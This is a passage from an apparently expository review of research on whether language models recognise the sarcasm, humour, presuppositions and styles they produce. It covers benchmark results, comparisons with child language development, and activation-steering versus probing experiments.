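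The Bayes argument gave reason to expect this caricature, and the researchers also measured how much it harms detection. They trained a small detector on ChatGPT's texts and tested it on real tweets labelled by their writers. They then tried to make the training texts more realistic, for example by having ChatGPT rewrite real tweets in sarcastic and sincere versions. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F-scores for sarcastic and sincere tweets.

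| Training texts | Macro-F1 on real tweets | Accepted as real |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, plain request | 0.48 | 4% |
| ChatGPT, rewriting real tweets | 0.55 | 15% |
| ChatGPT, real tweets and a list of kinds of sarcasm | 0.51 | 20% |
| ChatGPT, keeping only texts that looked real | 0.26 | 56% |
| Real tweets | 0.60 | 95% |

A detector that called every tweet sincere would score 0.43, so the one trained on plain requests had learned very little that applied to real sarcasm. When the researchers kept only the texts that looked real, by discarding those their classifier recognised as ChatGPT's, the score fell to 0.26. The remaining texts may have looked real partly because they weren't very sarcastic.

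The most informative result comes from asking ChatGPT itself whether each real tweet was sarcastic. It scored 0.59, almost the same as the detector trained on real tweets. If it had judged tweets by comparing them with the stock sarcasm it usually writes, it should have done worse, so it more probably drew on the sarcasm, and the discussion of sarcasm, in its training data. The comparison with the detector isn't exact, because ChatGPT is a far larger model, and Veselovsky and colleagues suspect that the detector was too small to learn sarcasm well.

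ChatGPT could also write sarcasm beyond the stock examples. The later texts in each batch of ten usually had more interesting kinds of sarcasm and a wider range of topics than the first, so a user who asks for only one sarcastic comment mostly sees the stereotype.

### Detectors trained on model-written text

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, ran a similar experiment on ten tasks to test whether the loss depends on how subjective a task is. They had GPT-3.5 write 3,000 examples for each label, trained detectors on them, and tested the detectors on real text. In a second condition, GPT-3.5 saw a few real examples before it wrote each new one. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the BERT-based detectors on five of the tasks.

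| Task | Trained on real text | On text from a plain request | On text written after real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news story | 95.3 | 89.3 | 91.6 |
| Spam messages | 98.8 | 95.1 | 94.8 |
| Irony in tweets | 73.9 | 63.6 | 81.9 |
| Sarcastic headlines | 90.3 | 51.2 | 64.8 |
| Humour | 97.0 | 61.7 | 87.0 |

Li and colleagues also asked 54 people to compare the tasks in pairs and say which was more objective. The loss was small for tasks that people considered objective, such as spotting spam, and much larger for subjective ones. For sarcastic headlines, a detector trained on text generated from plain requests was hardly better than guessing. Within individual tasks, the detectors also did better on texts that human annotators agreed about.

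Irony is an exception, since detectors trained on examples that GPT-3.5 wrote after seeing real tweets beat those trained on real tweets by eight points. This may be because the real tweets had unreliable labels, whereas GPT-3.5 was always told whether to write something ironic, but the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

Detectors trained on human sarcasm also transfer poorly, so the losses alone don't measure how badly GPT-3.5 imitates sarcasm. In the tests by Yi and colleagues, detectors trained on one group of people's irony often failed on another group's, even though people wrote all the text. The debate posts that Jang and Frassinelli studied are aggressive and provocative, while the tweets are mostly self-deprecating, and a detector trained on only one kind will miss the other. A large loss therefore shows that the requested examples differ from the test set, but they may still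 resemble other real sarcasm.

The sarcastic headlines come from *The Onion*, a satirical news site, and the others from HuffPost, so a detector trained on the real headlines can score well by learning to tell the two outlets apart. GPT-3.5 could have written clearly sarcastic headlines without imitating *The Onion*. Its 39-point loss probably exaggerates both how well the first detector recognised sarcasm and how badly GPT-3.5 wrote it.

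Jang and Frassinelli found that detectors trained on their own dataset transferred best to the others. The people who wrote the replies in that dataset responded naturally to situations that invited sarcasm, without being told to be sarcastic, and about a third of their replies were sarcastic. The dataset differs from the others in other ways too, so this isn't a clean test, but it suggests another way to get realistic examples from a model. Instead of asking for sarcasm, a researcher could describe an annoying friend and ask what the model would say to him.

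Model-written examples can work well as training data for less subjective categories. In *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025), a simple classifier trained only on text written by several language models did about as well as or better than prompted open models on every task except sentiment. It beat GPT-4 on one task.

### Jokes

People disagree about what is funny, as they do about what is sarcastic, but a joke usually contains everything needed to understand it. That may be why real examples helped much more with humour than with sarcastic headlines in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Accuracy on humour rose from 62% to 87% when GPT-3.5 had seen a few real texts first. The test was also easy, because the texts without humour were news headlines, and a detector can tell a joke from a headline by its form alone.

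When people ask for a joke without giving any details, a model can keep repeating a few stock jokes. In 2023, Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT, and over 90% were repeats of the same 25. A typical one was "Why did the scarecrow win an award? Because he was outstanding in his field."

A model can repeat the joke "Why did the scarecrow win an award? Because he was outstanding in his field" from memory, so telling it is weak evidence that the model can recognise puns. A good hard negative would replace "outstanding" with "excellent", which keeps the question, the scarecrow and the rhythm but loses the pun, because "excellent" can't also mean "standing outside". A detector that had learned only the usual form of a joke would accept both versions. Jentzsch and Kersting found that ChatGPT could explain real jokes correctly but also invented explanations for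 jokes that made no sense, and that a text with the usual features of a joke could mislead it.

Models can write such hard negatives themselves, and these would be harder to tell from jokes than the flat sentences GPT-4 was given beside its own funny rewrites. In 2024, Zachary Horvitz and colleagues had models edit jokes to remove the humour while changing as little as possible. Human judges found the models good at this, and better at it than at making serious text funny. This is some evidence that models can locate the words that make a joke work, since they have to change those words to remove the humour. Models also seem better here at recognising humour than at producing it. Changing one word is enough to ruin the scarecrow joke, but writing a new one requires a word with two suitable meanings and a story that fits both.

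### Would larger models and more context close the gap?

The poor results may be due to older models and too little context. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are far behind the models of late 2026, and most of the tests gave them a single tweet or a few lines of script. A stronger model that could read the whole conversation might do much better.

Changing the prompt alone can greatly improve sarcasm detection. In *Pragmatic Metacognitive Prompting Improves LLM Performance on Sarcasm Detection*, Lee, Fong and colleagues (2024) had models consider what a text implies, what it takes for granted, what the speaker wants, and whether the speaker is pretending. The models then reviewed this analysis before giving a verdict. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 64% to 87% on tweets and from 67% to 79% on MUStARD, whereas ordinary step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 59% and 58% respectively. This improvement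 suggests that whether reasoning helps depends on what the model reasons about, although Zhang and colleagues had suggested that it doesn't help because people grasp sarcasm all at once.

The same method helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet much less, raising its score from 75% to 82% on tweets but lowering it from 75% to 73% on MUStARD. Still, another model gained 23 points with no change to its weights, so a low score from a bare question is weak evidence about what a model can recognise.

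Adding relevant background material to the prompt can also help. *The Register Gap* (2026) cites a retrieval method that does this and improved macro-F1 on sarcasm by up to 9.87%. It also describes how switching from Standard English into Pidgin can itself be a sign of sarcasm in Nigeria. Most tests would miss this cue because the usual datasets are in English only or come from richer countries. Even with the full conversation, a model might not know what the switch means.

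Text also leaves out tone of voice, but a model given this context won't necessarily use it as people do. *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?* (2026) varied the speed, pitch and loudness of artificial speech, and compared people's ratings of how sarcastic it sounded with a model's. The two sets of ratings were not significantly correlated. Loudness influenced people's ratings most but barely affected the model's, which depended mainly on how slowly the voice spoke.

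In their July 2026 survey, *Towards High-Level Semantic Intelligence*, Song, Yang and colleagues treat understanding and generating humour and sarcasm as separate tasks, and conclude that both are still difficult for current systems. None of the experiments described here used the strongest models of late 2026, so they can't show how much of the gap remains.

The reply is convincing about sarcasm that an informed reader would notice. By 2022, trained detectors were better than individual readers at predicting whether writers had labelled their own text as sarcastic. Nothing in these results suggests that chatbots can't do the same with a good prompt and the surrounding conversation. A user can get part of the benefit by pasting in the earlier messages and saying who the people are.

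The argument is much less convincing for sarcasm that depends on unwritten context. Given only the words of the tweet about the weekend's weather, a model of any size can at best estimate how often people would say this sarcastically. If a test requires a yes or no answer, the model will sometimes be wrong, however skilled it is. A perfect score on tweets like these would be a reason to suspect that the model had seen the labels in training.

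## Do models that judge implied meaning well also produce it well?

Presupposition is easier to test than sarcasm. Particular words usually signal what a sentence takes for granted, whereas only the writer of a sarcastic comment knows for certain that it was sarcastic. For example, both "Anna stopped smoking" and "Anna didn't stop smoking" presuppose that she used to smoke. Researchers can therefore use the same material to test a model as a listener, which judges whether someone else's wording suits the situation, and as a speaker, which has to find suitable wording itself.

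In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) tested 14 models on judging and producing implied meaning, and found that many were much better at judging it. This doesn't contradict the claim that a model can recognise what it can produce, because that claim doesn't imply the reverse. A model that produced implied meaning well but judged it badly would count against the claim, and a few of the 14 lean that way.

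### Loaded questions and "a sun"

Some questions presuppose something false. Sieker and Zarrieß give the example "How old is the current king of France?" A good answer is that France has no king, whereas giving an age accepts the presupposition.

Presupposition also affects the choice between words such as "the" and "a". People say "the sun" and not "a sun", although "a sun" isn't false. "The" presupposes that there is only one, and since everybody knows this, a speaker who says "a sun" seems to suggest that there are others. Linguists call the principle behind this Maximize Presupposition. When two wordings would otherwise convey the same thing, a speaker should use the one that presupposes more, as long as the presupposition is true. For example, someone taking fruit from a bag with one banana and three apples would say they took out "the banana" or "an apple".

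### The same items in both roles

The tests covered loaded questions, word choice and deduction.

As speakers, the models answered the loaded questions, which were in German and concerned politically sensitive subjects. Two earlier studies had collected these answers, one using invented scenarios and the other false claims, and human annotators had labelled each answer as accepting the false presupposition, rejecting it or unclear. Only a rejection counted as correct. As listeners, the models were given the question, an answer and a statement of the false presupposition, and had to choose the same label as the annotators. Human labels existed for only three of the 14 models, so this test covered only those three.

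In the word-choice task, which was also in German, the models read short stories about fruit. The speaker filled a gap with one of two given words, such as "the" or "a". The listener judged whether a completed sentence was appropriate.

The deduction task was in English. The speaker supplied a missing colour so that a conclusion followed from a set of statements, and the listener judged whether a complete conclusion followed.

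These are some of the results, as percentages of correct responses:

| Task | Model | As speaker | As listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded questions (scenarios) | Mistral-7B | 2 | 33 |
| | Llama 8B | 16 | 44 |
| | GPT-4o | 84 | 78 |
| Loaded questions (claims) | GPT-4o | 38 | 63 |
| Word choice | Qwen-3-14B | 42 | 98 |
| | GPT-4o | 67 | 92 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 97 | 99 |
| | GPT-5 | 100 | 86 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 82 |
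| Deduction | Llama 8B | 3 | 51 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 69 | 41 |
| | GPT-5 | 100 | 100 |

Qwen-3-14B was 56 percentage points better at judging other people's word choices than at choosing words itself. By contrast, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the right word but were 14 and 18 points worse at judging other people's choices. They still judged far better than the 50% expected from guessing, so their results don't refute the strong form of the claim.

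The weak form predicts that models that produce implied meaning better also tend to judge it better. Across all 14 models, the correlation between the two word-choice scores is only about 0.28, which is too weak in so small a sample to distinguish from no relationship.

### How much of the gap is real?

On loaded questions, a model guessing among the three labels would be right a third of the time. Mistral-7B scored 33% as a listener, which is 31 points higher than its score as a speaker but no evidence that it can recognise a rejected presupposition. Llama 8B did only a little better than guessing.

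The speaker also had a harder task. It was not told to look for false assumptions, so it had to notice the assumption, know that it was false and decide to challenge it. The listener was told which assumption was false and only had to compare it with the answer. A fairer test would give both roles the same warning or no warning.

Rejecting a presupposition is also a different task from producing one, closer to fact-checking than to imitation. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites earlier findings that models trained to identify and refute false presuppositions still don't do so reliably, and that models agree with false health claims more often when the question presupposes them more strongly.

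A score that counts only rejections would also reward a model that challenged every question. *Don't \`Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found that methods for making models reject more false presuppositions consistently made their answers to sound questions worse. The fact-checking component often rejected presuppositions merely because it couldn't verify them. Suppose 5% of questions contain a false presupposition, and a new method raises the share a model corrects from 40% to 80%. The method improves two answers in every hundred, but if it also makes the model challenge 5% of the sound questions, it makes almost five answers in every hundred worse.

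On word choice, some of the largest gaps come partly from replies that the researchers' program couldn't read. The models had to reply with one word, but only 66% of Qwen-3-14B's replies as a speaker were readable. It scored 42% on a choice between two words, below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that unreadable replies counted as wrong. If so, it chose correctly in about 64% of the readable ones. As a listener it scored 98% although only 82% of its judgements were readable, so the unreadable ones can't have counted against it there. Comparing only readable replies would reduce the gap from 56 points to about 34. Olmo-2-13B had an even larger gap of 71 points, but only 38% of its replies as a speaker were readable.

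The deduction results are even weaker. No model except GPT-5 judged more than 56% of the conclusions correctly, and guessing between true and false would give 50%. A speaker guessing a colour would usually be right less often, so Llama 8B's gap of 48 points shows only that a true-or-false question is easier to guess. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 5% as a listener because almost none of its replies were readable.

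GPT-4.1 is a more interesting case because all its replies were readable. It completed 69% of the conclusions correctly but did no better than guessing when it judged them. Deduction isn't a style, but if it were, this result would come close to refuting the strong form. Deduction is also hardly a pragmatic phenomenon in the usual sense, since whether a conclusion follows doesn't depend on who says it or why. GPT-4.1 also had to give its verdict without writing out any reasoning.

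The best evidence that models judge implied meaning better than they produce it comes from GPT-4o's results on word choice. It scored 25 points higher as a listener than as a speaker, even though nearly all its replies were readable and guessing would give 50% in both roles. Sieker and Zarrieß trace much of the asymmetry on this task to a preference for "a". As speakers, most models chose "a" correctly when the story required it, but many also chose it when the story required "the". The stories used "a", which may have led the models to repeat it. As listeners, they rejected the same mistake almost every time.

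### Does a right judgement go with a right answer?

Average scores can't show whether a model speaks correctly about the same items that it judges correctly. Sieker and Zarrieß therefore calculated

P(speaks correctly | judges correctly) − P(speaks correctly | judges incorrectly)

for each model and task. A large positive difference means that a correct judgement predicts a correct answer, and a difference near zero means that it predicts nothing.

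For GPT-4o, the two probabilities were 97.1% and 3.0% on the scenarios, and 60.9% and 4.9% on the claims. A bias in labelling could produce the same figures, so they are not strong evidence on their own that one ability supports both roles. Suppose a model judges 100 of its own answers, 84 of which reject the false presupposition, and labels all 100 as rejections. It is right about those 84 and wrong about the other 16, so the two probabilities are 100% and 0%, even though the model hasn't distinguished the answers that reject the presupposition from those that don't.

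The design suggests that GPT-4o judged its own answers, which would explain most of the result on the scenarios. The published percentages imply that it correctly labelled about 99% of the answers that rejected the presupposition, but only 10% to 16% of the others. On the claims, the figures were about 95% and 40%. If GPT-4o was judging its own answers, it often failed to detect that an answer had accepted a falsehood, even when the prompt identified the falsehood. People may have labelled some of those answers unclear.

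On word choice, the relationship was negative for most models. GPT-4o chose the right word for 64.4% of the items it judged correctly and for all of those it judged incorrectly. Sieker and Zarrieß suggest that recognising a violation may even interfere with choosing the right word. The preference for "a" offers a simpler explanation. Take some invented figures for a model that always writes "a":

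| The story requires | Items | Speaks correctly | Judges correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 100 | 0 | 98 |
| "a" | 100 | 100 | 85 |

This model chooses the correct word on 85 of the 183 items it judges correctly (46%), and on 15 of the 17 it judges incorrectly (88%). The relationship is negative only because the items that are easy for the model as speaker are slightly harder for it as listener. Among items that require the same word, judging correctly makes no difference. GPT-4o's figure of 100% also comes from only about 8% of the items. So the results show that correct judgement doesn't guarantee correct word choice, but they don't show that it hinders it.

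### Guessing a number from a clue

Most tests of pragmatic ability have the model either judge language or produce it, not both. *PUB* (Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) contains 14 multiple-choice tasks on presupposition, on what speakers suggest without saying, and on words such as "here" whose meaning depends on the situation. The models of the time did noticeably worse than people. Because the tasks are multiple-choice, they can't show whether a model would phrase something suitably itself.

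In *On the Same Wavelength?*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a game that can test both producing and interpreting implied meaning. A speaker sees a number on a scale from 0 to 100 between two opposites and gives a clue to help a listener guess it. For a point about three-quarters of the way from "hot" to "cold", a good clue is "early winter". The largest models were almost as accurate as people at guessing numbers from human clues.

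The models were less good at writing clues. People's guesses were off by an average of 15.5 points with clues from Qwen3 32B, compared with 9.0 with human clues. Asking the model to reason step by step reduced the error only to 14.2.

Having the model act as its own listener helped more. Qiu and colleagues generated 32 possible clues and weighted each one by

P(model writes the clue | number) × P(model guesses the number | clue)

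This weighting reduced the error to 11.9, or 11.6 when combined with step-by-step reasoning. When the target was 60 on a scale from "short" to "long", the model's original clue was "jeans", and people guessed 84 on average. After weighting, it chose "novella", and they guessed 49. The model's ability as a listener therefore contained information that it hadn't used as a speaker. In the earlier result, Alpaca's judgements of style also improved without anyone giving it the right answers, but here the model's judgements improved its writing.

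The method also made the clues suit the model better than they suited people. When Qwen3 32B guessed, its best clues led to an error of 6.8, compared with 9.9 for the human clues. When people guessed, the human clues were better, so a test in which the model judged its own clues would have wrongly ranked them above the human ones.

However, each human clue was the best of several, chosen after other people had tried guessing from them. An ordinary person's first clue would probably have been worse, so these figures overstate the gap between people and the model.

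### Describing things to a partner

In a reference game, the speaker describes one of several objects so that the listener can pick it out. *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?* (Jian and Siddharth, 2024) gives the example of a room with a small red desk, a small yellow desk and a large red chair. A friend who says "the red one" probably means the red desk, because "the chair" would have been a simpler way to identify the chair. A good speaker anticipates this reasoning and leaves out whatever the listener doesn't need.

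One study compared the probabilities that a small Llama 3 model gave to different descriptions of an object with those from a mathematical model of a speaker who chooses useful descriptions. Llama tended to favour full, literal descriptions over short ones that would have been enough. When asked whether a description was true of an object, it was right 97.3% of the time, so it was much better at judging truth than at choosing a useful description. But judging truth is easier than judging usefulness, so this result doesn't directly compare judging implied meaning with producing it.

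People also shorten their descriptions as they get used to each other. A patient who first asks for "the medicine for my back pain in a small blue bottle" may ask for "my back meds" a week later. Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, tested whether five models that can process images would do this over six rounds with the same four pictures. GPT-4 became more accurate as a listener over the rounds, much as people do, but none of the models became more efficient as speakers. The descriptions by GPT-4, Gemini and Claude became longer.

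These three models shortened their descriptions when told to, but they kept changing the words, which makes a listener's job harder. They settled on stable short names only after they were also told to reuse words from earlier rounds. So at least part of the difference between the roles comes from the models' default behaviour rather than their ability. The same may be true of the loaded questions, which the speakers answered without instructions.

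More recent studies still find weaknesses in models as speakers. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) describes models that include unnecessary details and still fail to single out the object. Training them on predictions of where a human listener would look produced much better descriptions. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of models can settle on the same labels without developing the names specific to their partnership that pairs of people develop.

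Models aren't always good listeners in these games either. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models* (2025) found that models did substantially worse than people when the models had no relevant earlier exchanges to draw on. In *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners* (2025), large Qwen models came close to human accuracy at identifying simple patches of colour from descriptions, but two other model families did not do so reliably.

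### Presuppositions in political speeches

Political speeches are a better test of whether a model can produce presuppositions, since speakers use presuppositions to pass off opinions as shared knowledge. When the Italian politician Giorgia Meloni promised to smash "the Euromonster", she took it for granted that such a monster exists. Listeners are less likely to question an insult that a speaker presupposes than one stated openly.

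*ChatGPT for President!* (Garassino, Brocca and Masia, 2025) compares speeches by French and Italian politicians with imitations by ChatGPT-4. The imitations contained many potentially manipulative presuppositions, but these were less varied and inventive than the politicians' own. ChatGPT often used verbs of change in stock phrases. For example, a promise to "start building" a powerful Europe presupposes that nobody has started yet. The politicians made more use of descriptions like "the Euromonster".

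Garassino and colleagues say these differences are hard to see with the naked eye, so the imitations may well convince an ordinary reader. A model that recognised only the presuppositions it usually writes would miss many of the politicians' own, as with ChatGPT's stock sarcasm. But the researchers didn't ask ChatGPT to find presuppositions in either set of speeches, so we can't tell from the study whether it would miss them.

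In a 2022 study described by Garassino and colleagues, Jad Kabbara and Jackie Cheung found that BERT and similar models can seem to recognise presuppositions by relying on superficial clues. "It is Helena that talked about Cheryl" presupposes that somebody talked about Cheryl, and the models always recognised that "No one talked about Cheryl" contradicts it. They did much worse on contradictions without "no one", so they had apparently learned to look for those words. These models are far weaker than current chatbots, but the test is useful because it shows that a model can score perfectly without working out what a sentence takes for granted.

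### Children who speak better than they understand

Sieker and Zarrieß compare their results with human development. They cite a 2012 study of more than 100,000 young children by Marc Bornstein and Charlene Hendricks, which found that children generally understand more than they can say. *Production-Comprehension Asymmetries in Child Language* (Grimm, Müller and colleagues, 2011) collects research on several exceptions, including pronouns and negation.

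Word order is one of the best-documented cases of children producing a form correctly before they reliably understand it. Cannizzaro and Hendriks (2020), in *Production Before Comprehension in the Emergence of Transitive Constructions*, tested Dutch children on sentences such as "The car is pushing the cow". In one task, the children heard a sentence and pointed to whichever of two moving pictures showed the right one doing the pushing. In the other, they described a picture to a puppet. Two-year-olds pointed to the right picture 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, but used the right word order in 81% of their own sentences. Three-year-olds scored 70% and 92%. The evidence comes mainly from the three-year-olds, because only five of the fifteen two-year-olds produced enough usable sentences.

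Cannizzaro and Hendriks favour an explanation with two rules, that the subject comes before the object and that the subject is more likely than the object to be a living thing. Adults give priority to word order. A child who gives priority to living things will take "The car is pushing the cow" to mean that the cow is pushing the car. When the same child describes a picture of a car pushing a cow, the child already knows which is pushing, so only the rule about word order applies.

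The children understood sentences better when the subject was an animal and when the object was a vehicle, as this account predicts. But they also produced the right word order more often when the subject was an animal, which the account doesn't predict.

Another possible explanation is that tests of understanding are too demanding for small children, so Cannizzaro and Hendriks also recorded where the children looked when they didn't have to point. The children looked at the right picture no more than about 60% of the time, whereas adults reached almost 80%. However, the adults were doing the equivalent of the pointing task on a keyboard, and the older children may have been bored.

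The difficulty of the test seems to matter for pronouns. According to *A closer look at pronoun comprehension*, children use words such as "him" and "himself" correctly by age four, but in several studies they understood "him" no better than chance until as late as seven. *Preschoolers' comprehension of pronouns and reflexives* reports signs of understanding in the eye movements of three- and four-year-olds, and suggests that tests requiring a response may hide this ability. The evidence on stress, as in "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR", is also mixed. Chen and van den Bergh (2025), in *The Production-Comprehension Relationship in the Acquisition of Prosodic Focus Marking*, report that earlier studies of four- and five-year-olds disagree about whether production comes before comprehension.

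Only the speaker starts with the intended meaning, both when children make mistakes with word order and in the sarcasm tests where Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote sarcasm better than it recognised it. Cannizzaro and Hendriks prefer the explanation that children use the same rules for speaking and listening, but that a rule can affect one without affecting the other. Unequal scores in speaking and listening therefore don't show that a child or a language model has separate knowledge for each.

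## Do the same internal features produce and detect a style?

Researchers can test whether producing and recognising a style use the same internal mechanisms. The test is more direct in a language model than in a child, because they can record the model's activations, change some of them, and see which abilities change.

### What an activation vector is

At every layer of a language model, each token has its own list of activations. In Gemma 2 2B, each list has 2,304 numbers. To find out how a model represents pirate talk, a researcher can compute

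v = average activations on pirate texts − average activations on plain texts

The result, v, is an activation vector. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes, which may make the text more like pirate talk, or subtracts it, which may make the text less so. The researcher can also use v to detect pirate talk in a finished text, by multiplying each activation by the matching number in v and adding up the products. A high total suggests pirate talk.

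Detection shows only a correlation, but steering shows that the direction can change the output. To show that the model normally relies on the direction, a researcher has to remove it and see what the model can no longer do.

The Bayes argument gives a reason to expect the same direction in activation space to both detect and produce a style. If the model represents the log odds of pirate talk as a weighted sum of its activations, computing that sum detects the style, and adding a positive multiple of the weights to the activations raises the odds. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) builds on a similar argument that all the directions that make a concept more probable are parallel if the model has learned the right log odds.

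But the direction that best detects a style can differ from v, the average difference. For example, a model might have only two activations per text, both averaging 0 on plain texts and 2 on pirate texts. Within each kind of text, the two are independent and normally distributed. The first has a standard deviation of 1, and the second's is 4 because it also depends on the subject. The vector v weights them equally and ranks a pirate text above a plain one 75% of the time. The best detector gives the second activation one sixteenth as much weight as the first and succeeds 93% of the time. Adding that detector's direction to the activations would barely change the second one, so it would steer poorly if later layers require both to produce pirate talk.

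### Vectors that do both

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, their method starts from a description of a character trait, automatically collects activations with and without the trait, and takes the difference between their averages. Researchers can use the same vector to monitor the trait or to change how strongly the model shows it. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses such vectors for both monitoring and steering, at the same layer, while models decide how much money to share or whether to cooperate.

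The evidence for steering is causal. In *PERSONA* (2026), adding more of a trait vector raised models' scores on a personality questionnaire roughly in proportion, for every vector except "dependable". However, questionnaire answers are not a writing style, and the results for personality are mixed. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites Frising and Balcells, who found that directions for the "Big Five" personality traits were effective for detection but weaker for steering.

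Ackerman and Panickssery found a vector related to authorship in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. They used 290 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a person, where the model had attributed both correctly. They took the model's average activations when judging its own texts, subtracted its average activations when judging the human texts, and then removed the part related to merely answering "A", "Yes" or "Me".

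Adding the vector at the right layer and strength made the model claim to have written every text it was shown, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them. Removing the vector's direction while the model answered reduced the share of texts it claimed from about 50% to under 30%, so the model seems to rely on that direction. The removal had no effect on its answers to unrelated questions.

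They also added the vector only to the activations for the text being judged, not to those for the answer. This also changed the verdict, even when the model had to choose between two texts and answer with just a number. The vector can therefore change how the model processes a text as well as what it generates afterwards.

The evidence that the vector detects the model's style without intervention is much weaker. The model's own texts activated it slightly more than human texts did. But in one dataset, the correlation between that activation and the probability that the model would claim its own text was only 0.11, so the activation accounted for about 1% of the variation. Removing the vector from the texts made the model less confident in the right answer in 53% to 58% of trials, where 50% would mean no effect.

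These experiments also measured whether the model claims a text, not whether it writes more like itself, so they don't show whether the same direction helps to produce the style. G. found a stronger correlation for imitated styles (−0.88). The further a persona's average activations were from the assistant's, the less often the assistant claimed the persona's text. But that result involved no intervention. G. and Lindsey did intervene, and found that many of the directions from which they could read Llama's entropy hardly affected that entropy.

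### Good detectors that steer badly

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts were mostly words and topics, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. GPT-4o mini wrote texts that contained each concept, as well as hard negatives that used a related word in a different sense. To test steering, a language model rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any one made the overall score zero.

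Some of the methods use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given token. The encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder turns the features back into activations. Each feature therefore has an encoder direction for detection and a decoder direction for steering.

| Method | Detection (AUROC, %) | Steering (0 to 2) |
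|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 94.2 | 0.24 |
| Linear classifier | 94.0 | 0.10 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 93.8 | 0.54 |
| Vector trained to make texts with the concept more probable | 91.2 | 0.03 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 69.5 | 0.17 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen for detection | 91.7 | 0.16 |

The linear classifier and the difference between averages detected concepts almost equally well, but the difference between averages steered the model more than twice as well. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detected a concept raised the detection score by 22 points but did not improve steering. So how well a direction detects a concept is a poor guide to how well it will produce that concept.

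The direction trained for both tasks shows that a compromise is possible. It detected concepts about as well as the best methods and was the best of these six at steering, though asking for the concept in a prompt worked better still (0.89). The vector trained only for production, by making the texts more probable, also detected concepts well. However, it was nearly useless for steering by the benchmark's measure, so it isn't an example of good production bringing good recognition.

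A classifier that only counted words had an AUROC of 91.4% on the same detection test. Vocabulary could therefore account for most of the high detection scores, which may not hold for styles that depend on rhythm or irony.

### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, suggest that autoencoders steer badly when researchers choose the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which make the model produce particular words.

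Two scores measure a feature's roles in detection and production separately. Both use the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction most promotes. The input score is a correlational measure, the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among these 20. The output score comes from an intervention, which amplifies the feature after the words "In my experience," and measures how much more probable and highly ranked the 20 tokens become.

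Few of the 6,800 features from two Gemma 2 models scored high on both measures. Features in the first half of a model's layers mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third mostly had high output scores. One early feature responded to the word "primary", but amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" repeatedly. A later feature made the model write about hair but did not respond to the word "hair" in a text.

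When Arad and colleagues kept only features with high output scores, the larger model's steering scores rose to 0.55 at one layer and 0.47 at another, roughly three times what Wu and colleagues had reported for autoencoders at those layers. But Arad and colleagues already got 0.29 and 0.39 without the filter, so the filter itself raised the scores by about 86% and 21%. The filtered averages also leave out the concepts whose features failed the filter. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) likewise argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

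These results show that detecting and producing a style can involve different features, but they don't show that the two involve separate knowledge. An early feature that detects a request for pirate talk could activate a later one that produces pirate talk. Both scores also depend on lists of individual tokens, so a feature for long sentences or deadpan humour could score low on both.

### Tone and format

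The gap between detection and steering seems to vary with the property being detected. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between a detector adjusted for variation, like the one in the two-activation example, and the plain difference between averages. They tested these directions for truthfulness and for positive or negative sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion weights. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, since a direction could otherwise seem effective just by disturbing the model more.

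The best detectors had an AUROC of 96% to 98%, compared with 60% to 89% for the difference between averages. But in every model, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference between averages than to the best detector. For truthfulness, steering with the best detector had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the difference between averages. For sentiment, it had 99% to 111% of the effect.

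Sentiment is the closer of the two to a style because it affects a text's tone, so this result fits the idea that coarse styles have nearly shared directions. But Sadeghi and Becker had used different kinds of text for detection and steering. When they matched the texts, the best directions still differed. For sentiment, the directions between the two ends also lost much or all of their advantage over the difference between averages. The original figures may therefore overstate how well a sentiment detector steers.

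Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, report an even closer match for output format. When they asked Gemma 2 2B for data in JSON, a common notation for computer programs, it always put the data between lines of backticks, called a fence, unless told not to. They subtracted the model's output weights for a backtick fence from those for an opening brace. Adding the resulting direction removed the fence every time, while none of 100 random directions did. The same direction distinguished cases where the model would write a fence from those where it wouldn't.

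However, this detects whether the model is about to write a fence, not whether someone else's finished text contains one. The direction is made from the weights that determine whether the model writes a fence or a brace, so it would almost certainly predict that choice. The result is good evidence of control over a simple format, but much weaker evidence of recognition.

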